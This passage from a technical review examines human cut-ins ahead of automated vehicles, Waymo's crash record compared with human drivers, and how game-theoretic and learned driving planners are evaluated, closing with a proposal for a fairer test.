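where $m$ is the penetration rate, $P$ the probability that a gap falls within the window and $t$ the time for which a cut-in disturbs the traffic. The product $m(1-m)$ is the chance that a human driver meets a CAV if the two are mixed at random. It is zero when all vehicles are of one type and highest at 50%.

With these inputs, capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles per hour when half the vehicles are CAVs. Capacity is lowest at a CAV share of about 45% and exceeds that of all-human traffic only when the share is above 85%. The minimum is probably below 50% because Song's CAVs themselves change lanes less often, which reduces the disturbance as their share grows.

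| Step | Status | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers recognise a CAV and are sure it will yield | Assumed | Reactions to identical driving by marked and unmarked cars |
| Drivers expect a human to hold speed | Assumed | How often people make room, and how often merging drivers expect it |
| Drivers accept 12 m ahead of a CAV and 23 m ahead of a human | Derived from the steps above and chosen payoffs | Gaps that drivers refuse as well as those they accept |
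| An aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 s | Assumed | Speeds of the vehicles behind recorded cut-ins |
| Capacity falls most at about 45% | Derived from all of these and random mixing | Capacity of similar roads with different penetration rates |

Song proves that exploitation must reduce capacity, but the proof assumes that exploitation happens and that each case disturbs traffic. It also leaves out any benefit from CAVs that damp traffic waves. The loss depends heavily on the 20 s value, ranging from about 1% to 9% when Song varied this time from 5 to 25 s.

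The traffic simulation also uses a window of 10 to 30 m, which is wider than the 12 to 23 m that the driver simulation produced. Song assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution, so at 30 vehicles per kilometre, 36% of gaps fall in the wider window and 21% in the narrower one.

A more serious problem is that the traffic simulation omits aggressive cut-ins ahead of human drivers, which Song's general formula includes. The simulation's update rule counts aggressive cut-ins only ahead of CAVs, so all-human traffic has none. Suppose the missing term is restored and drivers accept gaps of 12 m ahead of a CAV and 23 m ahead of a human, with 30 m still the limit for an ordinary lane change. At the same density, the disturbance from cut-ins then peaks at a penetration rate of about 27%, only 16% above its level in all-human traffic. The 45% figure therefore depends on the version of the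 model used and is not a forecast for real roads.

The measurements by Alhuraish and colleagues support the direction of Song's premise but not its size. They found a difference of 2 m, compared with Song's 11 m, and more than half of the cut-ins ahead of human drivers were at gaps under 10 m, which Song's driver would never attempt. The comparison is rough because their detector ignored gaps over 25 m and much of their traffic was slower than the traffic on Song's motorway. The experiment by Broaddus and colleagues with a yielding car also casts doubt on the certainty that Song assumes, although those drivers had met the car only a few times.

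Song suggests that CAVs could close the window by keeping gaps under 12 m where many vehicles change lanes. At the model's free-flow speed of 30 m/s, 12 m is a time gap of 0.4 s, no longer than some of the actuation lags in the earlier safety-filter studies. Song plans to test the model against recordings of real mixed traffic.

### The crash record of Waymo's robotaxis

Crash records show how encounters with automated vehicles turn out. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published the paper in July 2026.

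| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Striking another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being struck from behind | 40% lower |

The study covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates behind the first row as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate comes from nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, which implies roughly 64 crashes. That is enough to rule out chance for the overall difference, but the results for individual crash types are based on fewer crashes.

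The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers. Companies must report even minor incidents involving automated vehicles to the federal government, whereas the state databases for human drivers contain only crashes that the police recorded. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For example, they counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a case where a person complained of pain and then left the scene (Carrier Management, 2026). Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% reportable, including 89 that involved Waymo's vehicles.

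These judgements could be wrong in either direction, but Waymo's count would have to be about three times as high to match the human rate. People also fail to report some crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The mileage for human drivers is a regional figure, so the two groups may have driven on different mixes of roads and at different times of day.

Waymo's cars are struck from behind less often per mile than cars driven by humans. The reduction is smaller than for crashes overall, however, so these crashes make up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers'. A list of robotaxi crashes alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that people are especially likely to run into these cars.

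The lower rate does not show that people respond faster behind a Waymo car. Suppose a driver follows at 15 m/s with a gap of 18 m and can brake at 7 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the driver avoids a collision with a response delay of up to 1.2 s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the limit rises to 1.6 s. Gentler braking, less frequent braking or a longer gap behind the car could each reduce crashes without any change in the driver's delay. To separate these effects, researchers would need the speeds and gaps before each conflict, and the times when the conflict became visible and the driver responded, including for conflicts that ended without a crash.

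The comparison of robotaxis with human drivers also cannot test cooperation between vehicles, because it does not vary whether cars exchange messages or adjust their plans for one another. A test of cooperation would have to compare the same automated vehicles on the same roads with the radio link on and off.

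## Analytical games and learned models compared

The boundary between analytical games and learned models is blurred, because cars in self-play also pursue payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, distinguishes them by method. Self-play finds behaviour by trial and error, whereas a game-theoretic planner computes or approximates an equilibrium directly. The results can be similar. Lin and Tian cite a merging policy trained by reinforcement learning whose decisions were comparable to a game's solution.

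### The premises on each side

The case for games has four premises:

- Behaviour in an encounter follows from payoffs that a modeller can write down.
- Engineers can inspect those payoffs to find out why the planner expected a driver to yield.
- A few payoff weights need little data.
- Drivers keep the same payoffs in new situations, so predictions carry over. *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), a review of game-based planners, likewise argues that games do not rely on a specific distribution of data.

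The case for learned models has three:

- Real behaviour departs from any payoff simple enough to write down.
- Recordings capture what the modeller omits, such as habit, hesitation and local custom.
- The traffic a car will meet resembles the traffic in the recordings.

### Do drivers act as if they were playing a game?

According to the 2026 survey, early work by Kita showed that a game-theoretic model explains motorway merging better than a fixed minimum gap does. A fixed gap is a weak baseline, and Khakpour and colleagues compared their game with stronger models, using the 819 vehicles described earlier. They predicted each vehicle's movement with parameters fitted to other vehicles, and gave every model the route but no positions after the start.

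| Model | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 m |
| Same payoffs, but drivers minimise everyone's total cost | 7.77 m |
| Same payoffs, but drivers ignore their effect on others | 7.78 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.38 m |
| SUMO (hand-written rules) | 11.06 m |

The game outperformed the version without mutual anticipation by 0.47 m for vehicles with another vehicle nearby, but by only 0.07 m for the rest, as one would expect if drivers anticipate each other.

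The advantage is small compared with an error of over 7 m, most of which is error in timing. It also disappeared on 96 further vehicles when the models were given each vehicle's final position, with all five errors between 4.1 and 4.4 m. The learned model was a simple one that weighs six features of a trajectory and assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, so the result is little evidence about large neural networks.

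Games also make assumptions about timing. A Nash game usually has both players choose at once and a Stackelberg game has one move first, but neither type fits all traffic. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,879 encounters from six collections of recorded traffic, noting when each vehicle first departed from the speed its route would suggest. In merges, both vehicles did so within 0.4 s of each other in 44 to 59% of cases, depending on the collection, and one did so clearly after the other in 34 to 48%. When there was an order, it usually stayed the same throughout the encounter.

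However, moving first does not make a driver the leader. In the cases Li and colleagues could assess, the second vehicle responded to the first only about 41% of the time, and otherwise it had already begun to change speed. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 s, faster than the average response times in the experiments described earlier. Many of these drivers had probably anticipated the other's move, or both were reacting to something else. Li and colleagues say that timing does not establish what drivers want or whether they reach an equilibrium.

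### Do payoffs carry over to new situations?

The payoffs caused the collisions mentioned earlier, which occurred in 43% of Khakpour and colleagues' tight conflicts. The penalty for touching another vehicle was capped, so a driver about to make contact scored better by accepting the penalty than by braking. The payoffs described everyday driving well but not near misses, and this fault did not show up in the recordings because the recorded vehicles rarely came close to each other.

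The evidence better supports the premise that engineers can inspect a game. The researchers found the fault and repaired it by changing the payoffs. Raising one number, the weight on avoiding conflicts, from 100 to 1,000 cut collisions from 43% to 12%. It also made braking gentler, because drivers adjusted earlier. A neural network with the same fault has no such number to change and would probably need retraining.

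The game also needed little data. Its 370 scenes lasted about 8 s each, or roughly 50 minutes in total, compared with the 447,000 hours that Baniodeh and colleagues used at Waymo. But those 50 minutes did not determine the conflict weight, the payoff that matters most in an emergency, because it made no clear difference to the fit for 71% of the vehicles tested. Some learned models also need little human data. Cornelisse and colleagues combined self-play with just 30 minutes of human driving.

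### Do recordings capture what the modeller omits?

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *nuPlan-R* that a learned model can reproduce recorded traffic more closely than the Intelligent Driver Model. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into trajectories step by step, to drive the cars around a planner under test, and compared its traffic with recordings. On a measure where 0 means identical, its distribution of times to collision differed from the recorded one by 0.015, compared with 0.062 for the Intelligent Driver Model. The learned drivers' paths were also almost as varied as the recorded ones.

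The network evidently captured something that a simple car-following rule leaves out. But that rule is not a game-theoretic model, so the result does not show that networks describe human drivers better than game-theoretic models do.

### The same questions for both

| Question | Analytical game | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Little for most weights, but close encounters for the safety-related ones | From minutes (with self-play) to hundreds of thousands of hours |
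| Computing time as vehicles are added | Can rise steeply unless the game is simplified | Mostly spent in advance, in training |
| Several equilibria | Explicit, but the planner has to choose one | Appear as several possible futures with probabilities |
| Unfamiliar situations | Prediction follows from payoffs that may be wrong there | Prediction may have no support in the data |
| Response delay | A number that an engineer can set | Hidden in the network, unless the simulator adds one |
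| What can be proved | Properties of the equilibrium, given the payoffs | Little about the network, more about a safety filter around it |

Khakpour and colleagues' solver took 1.9 s for two vehicles, 5.2 s for three and 10.4 s for four. These times are acceptable for simulating an encounter of about 8 s but far too slow for a car that replans every 0.1 s. Speed depends largely on how much the model leaves out, and simplified games are much faster. The adaptive potential game described earlier ran ten times a second with up to twelve vehicles.

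Both approaches have difficulty when an interaction has several equilibria. Suppose the merging car goes first in half of the recorded merges and the main-road driver in the other half. A network that predicts each vehicle separately gives each a 50% chance of going first. Combining the two predictions implies a 25% chance that both go first, although this never happened in the recordings. Predicting the two vehicles jointly avoids the error. A game contains both orders as equilibria, but Khakpour and colleagues' solver returns only one. Which one it returns can depend on the starting guess, as with iterated best response.

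### Proofs about the model and guarantees about the road

A proof that a game has an equilibrium does not rule out a collision, because an equilibrium can include one if the model's payoffs penalize braking more than contact. Khakpour and colleagues tested their solutions by searching for a better plan for each driver while holding the other vehicles' plans fixed. Where the solver had converged, 93 to 94% of drivers could not improve their objective value by more than 1%. This confirms that the solver works but does not show that real drivers have the same objectives.

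A worst-case game comes closer to guaranteeing safety on the road. In *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Autonomous Driving Decision Making*, Zhang and Luo review one by Zhang and Fisac in which a hidden road user tries to hit the automated vehicle, which tries to escape. The solution identifies every starting position from which the vehicle can always avoid a collision. Like the reachable sets described earlier, it relies on assumed limits to how the other road user can move, not on their payoffs or response delay. The vehicle's sensors and brakes must also work as modelled.

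Zhang and Luo also describe a less cautious method by Chiu and others, which treats the other drivers as hostile for the first part of the plan and cooperative after that, as if they were briefly distracted. This could roughly account for response delay, but it is still pessimistic, because a driver who has not yet responded usually holds their speed and does not steer towards the CAV.

### Inferring payoffs from recorded driving

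Many planners combine analytical games with learned models. The simplest combination keeps the game but learns its payoffs. Inverse reinforcement learning usually does this for one driver at a time and takes the other vehicles' movements as given. An inverse game estimates all the drivers' payoffs together and assumes that the drivers were responding to each other. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) describes the standard version, which assumes that the recorded drivers were in a Nash equilibrium and finds the payoffs that make the recording most likely.

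The continuous merge from the section on games shows how this works. The driver wants a gap of 40 m after 4 s but dislikes braking. If $w$ is the weight on that dislike, the best response to a lead of $g$ metres is

$$d = \frac{8(40-g)}{64+w}$$

If an observer sees the driver brake at 1 m/s² when given a lead of 24 m, $w$ must be 64.

Now suppose that a driver with the same payoffs responds 1 s late. The driver brakes at 0.85 m/s² for the remaining 3 s, and the gap grows by 3.8 m instead of 8 m. An inverse game that omits the delay and fits only the final gap will infer braking at 0.48 m/s² for the full 4 s. It will then estimate $w$ at 202, more than three times the true value, so the delay will appear as a stronger aversion to braking.

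Inferring payoffs with an inverse game is also hard when different payoffs lead to the same outcome. In the two-by-two merge, a driver who holds speed while the CAV waits may have ordinary payoffs or may never yield to anyone. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) extends the method to infer what each driver thinks the others want. This could help with a driver who mistakenly expects the CAV to drop back, but it requires inferring even more from the same few seconds of movement.

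Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, combine an inverse game with a planner. A neural network reads the last second of movement and the map, and outputs four weights for each vehicle: reaching its goal, avoiding others, staying in its lane and limiting control effort. The network trained on 500 example trajectories, each compared with 30 alternatives from the same starting point. The planner then solves a game in which each vehicle minimises

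$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_t)\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the cost with the learned weights, $\pi_t$ the planned behaviour and $\tilde{\pi}_t$ a reference behaviour. The strength of the reference, $\lambda$, rises from 0.5 to 5 as the vehicle gets close to another one.

They tested it in 50 simulated motorway merges with five vehicles.

| Method | Collisions |
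|---|---|
| Full method | 0 |
| Same method with a fixed $\lambda$ | 1 |
| KLGame, an earlier method with a fixed $\lambda$ | 2 |
| Nash game in which plans do not react to deviations | 3 |
| Forecast at constant speed, then plan | 6 |

The difference between zero and six collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, which supports planning with a game rather than forecasting first. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues credit the varying $\lambda$ for the last improvement, but their settings make this doubtful. If distances are in metres, $\lambda$ is 3.2 when two vehicles' centres are 1 m apart and 0.55 at 3 m. A car is about 4.5 m long, so two cars in the same lane would touch before $\lambda$ rose noticeably.

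The proof that the game has a single equilibrium covers only one round of the calculation, in a simplified version of the game around the current plan, and it assumes that this plan is free of collisions. All five vehicles in the merging test were self-driving, so the test included no human drivers, real or simulated.

### Networks that imitate rounds of reasoning

*GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) builds the structure of a game into the network, following level-k reasoning. The first stage predicts several paths for each road user without accounting for the others' future movements. Each later stage takes all the predictions from the previous stage and revises each road user's paths in response to those of the others.

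Training rewards each stage for matching the recording. From the second stage onwards, it also adds a penalty for getting close to a path that the previous stage predicted for someone else:

$$\frac{1}{d+1}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest such path. The penalty is 1 at contact and 0.2 at 4 m, and it applies only within a safety margin. Huang and colleagues reported the best accuracy at the time on Waymo's benchmark for interacting pairs, in which a model makes six joint predictions of the next 8 s. They also reported leading results on the nuPlan planning benchmark.

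The stages only loosely resemble levels of reasoning. The network has no payoffs, and all its stages are trained to predict the same recorded outcome, so nothing ensures that one stage is a best response to the one before. Unlike a true level-0 player, even the first stage receives information about everyone's past movements. The structure may improve predictions, but an engineer cannot use it to infer what a driver wants or how far ahead they think.

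### Learned responses inside an optimising planner

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, keep the optimiser and learn how other vehicles respond to it. Their planner uses model predictive control with the automated vehicle as the Stackelberg leader. Leaving out the influence of other traffic, the model predicts the next state of a nearby vehicle $i$ (its position, speed and heading) as

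$$x_{i,t+1} = f(x_{i,t}, u_{i,t}) + \Delta t\left[B_i\, u_{A,t} + C_i\,(x_{A,t} - x_{A,t-1})\right]$$

The function $f$ is ordinary vehicle physics, and $u_{i,t}$ is the acceleration and steering that the network predicts for the driver. In the bracket, $u_{A,t}$ is the automated vehicle's own acceleration and steering, and $x_{A,t} - x_{A,t-1}$ is its latest change of state. A network trained on recordings supplies the matrices $B_i$ and $C_i$. For example, if the entry in $B_i$ that links the two vehicles' accelerations is −0.2 and the automated vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², the planner predicts that the other driver will slow down at 0.4 m/s².

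The response in the bracket takes effect within one step of 0.2 s, much sooner than a person could brake. A later response can enter only through $u_{i,t}$, which stays fixed while the optimiser searches for a plan. The resulting plan may therefore rely on a human response that comes too late.

The test used a stretch of US Highway 101 on which the automated vehicle had to change lanes three times to reach an exit. Hu and colleagues ran each planner 100 times in each of six combinations of traffic density and driving style. The averages are:

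| Planner | Reached the exit | Missed the exit | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-change rule | 39.3% | 43.0% | 17.7% |

Planning took up to 155 ms, within the 200 ms available. The planner had to keep a set distance from other vehicles, but 3 of the 600 runs ended in a collision. Collisions could still happen because the distance limit applied to the vehicles' predicted positions, which can differ from their real ones.

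These are large improvements, and the other drivers were simulated by Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, rather than by the planner's own model. But the comparison favoured MPCFormer because it had trained on recordings from the same road, while the reinforcement-learning planner kept the settings from its original study. No baseline used the same optimiser without the learned terms, so it is unknown how much those terms contributed. The researchers adjusted Vissim to match the road's traffic counts, average speed and number of lane changes, but these measures don't determine how late a driver responds to a car that cuts in.

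Another result suggests that the network learned correlations instead of responses. When the researchers changed the automated vehicle's future path so that it accelerated and moved left, the network predicted that the car in front would travel 4.1 m farther. They interpreted this as a sign of social awareness, but drivers have little reason to speed up because the car behind them does. In recordings, cars in the same lane tend to speed up together, usually because the one in front went first. The network also predicted that the car behind the gap on the left would travel 1.6 m farther, although its driver might have had to brake. A planner that relied on this model could expect a gap to open just because its own vehicle accelerates.

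### Reinforcement learning with the structure of a game

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning-Based Behavior-Aware Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a game to organise the training. Automated and human-driven vehicles play a Stackelberg game with each other, while vehicles of the same type play a cooperative Nash game. The method uses two-level reinforcement learning for the Stackelberg game. Such methods generally learn the follower's best reply to each of the leader's actions, then the leader's best action given those replies.

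Ordinary self-play could settle on either order in a merge. Fixing the leader in advance removes this ambiguity, but a real driver may not agree about who leads. The study tested four kinds of interaction in a purpose-built simulator. According to its abstract, the method has the potential to adapt to uncertain behaviour, but the abstract gives no collision rates or comparisons with other planners.

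### Which simulated drivers did each test use?

Peng and colleagues tested two planners with each of two kinds of simulated drivers in the same difficult scenes. PDM-Closed extends the Intelligent Driver Model, and Diffusion-Planner imitates recorded driving. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Intelligent Driver Model drivers | Learned drivers |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

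The ranking reverses, and each planner does better among drivers that resemble it. Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners, but it may instead be biased towards those planners, because Diffusion-Planner and the learned drivers are both diffusion models.

*CaRL* (2025) found a similar effect in a different set of nuPlan scenes. Diffusion-Planner scored 90 among replayed cars but 83 among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The paper's own planner, CaRL, which is trained by reinforcement learning, scored about 91 in both. The type of traffic therefore affects some learned planners more than others.

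Tests of game-theoretic planners often have the same weakness. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) reports 500 simulations per scenario, with the other drivers' preferred speeds drawn from a specified distribution of the kind the planner reasons about. None of these studies compares a game-theoretic planner with a large neural network in the same merges, among drivers that neither had modelled.

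### A fair test

A fair test would use merges from roads that supplied no data for fitting or training the planners. Many of the merges should be in dense traffic, where gaps are around 5 to 15 m and the safety of a merge depends on the length of the response delay. The test would compare a game, a learned model, a hybrid and the same hybrid without its learned terms, all with the same sensor data, actuation lag and computing time.

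The test should include some simulated drivers that neither maximise a payoff nor come from a network trained on similar recordings. Candidates include the risk-threshold model by Siebinga and colleagues and a model in which the driver accumulates evidence before braking. Using both would make the result less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. The test should also include payoff-maximising and learned drivers, because the drop in a planner's performance from familiar to unfamiliar drivers measures how much it relies on shared assumptions.

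Tests of a planner need to vary delay and style independently. If all the drivers who respond slowly were also aggressive, the results could not show which of the two the planner handles badly. Four delays from 0.5 to 2 s and three styles give twelve combinations, and some drivers should also expect the CAV to drop back. The drivers within each style should differ as well. When Khakpour and colleagues gave every simulated driver in a group the same average parameters, the spread of speeds was 81% of the recorded spread, compared with 92% when they used complete sets of parameters from individual drivers.

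The results should include collisions, failed merges and travel-time loss, for both the CAV and the drivers behind it. A planner that always stops at the end of the slip road avoids most collisions but is useless. Most planners have a caution setting, such as a minimum gap, so running each one at several settings would show how their collision counts compare at the same travel-time loss.

The test also needs about 4,700 runs per planner at each setting to reliably distinguish a collision rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. The studies above used between 50 and 600. Simulation can provide enough runs, but all the simulated drivers could share the same error. A smaller version of the test should therefore put people in a driving simulator, choose the planner at random for each merge and not tell participants which one they are facing.

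Comparing collisions at each response delay would be as informative as the overall ranking. If collisions rise sharply between delays of 1 and 2 s with the game but not with the network, the obvious remedy is to add a delay to the game. If they rise with both, the network has not learned from its training recordings how late people can respond.
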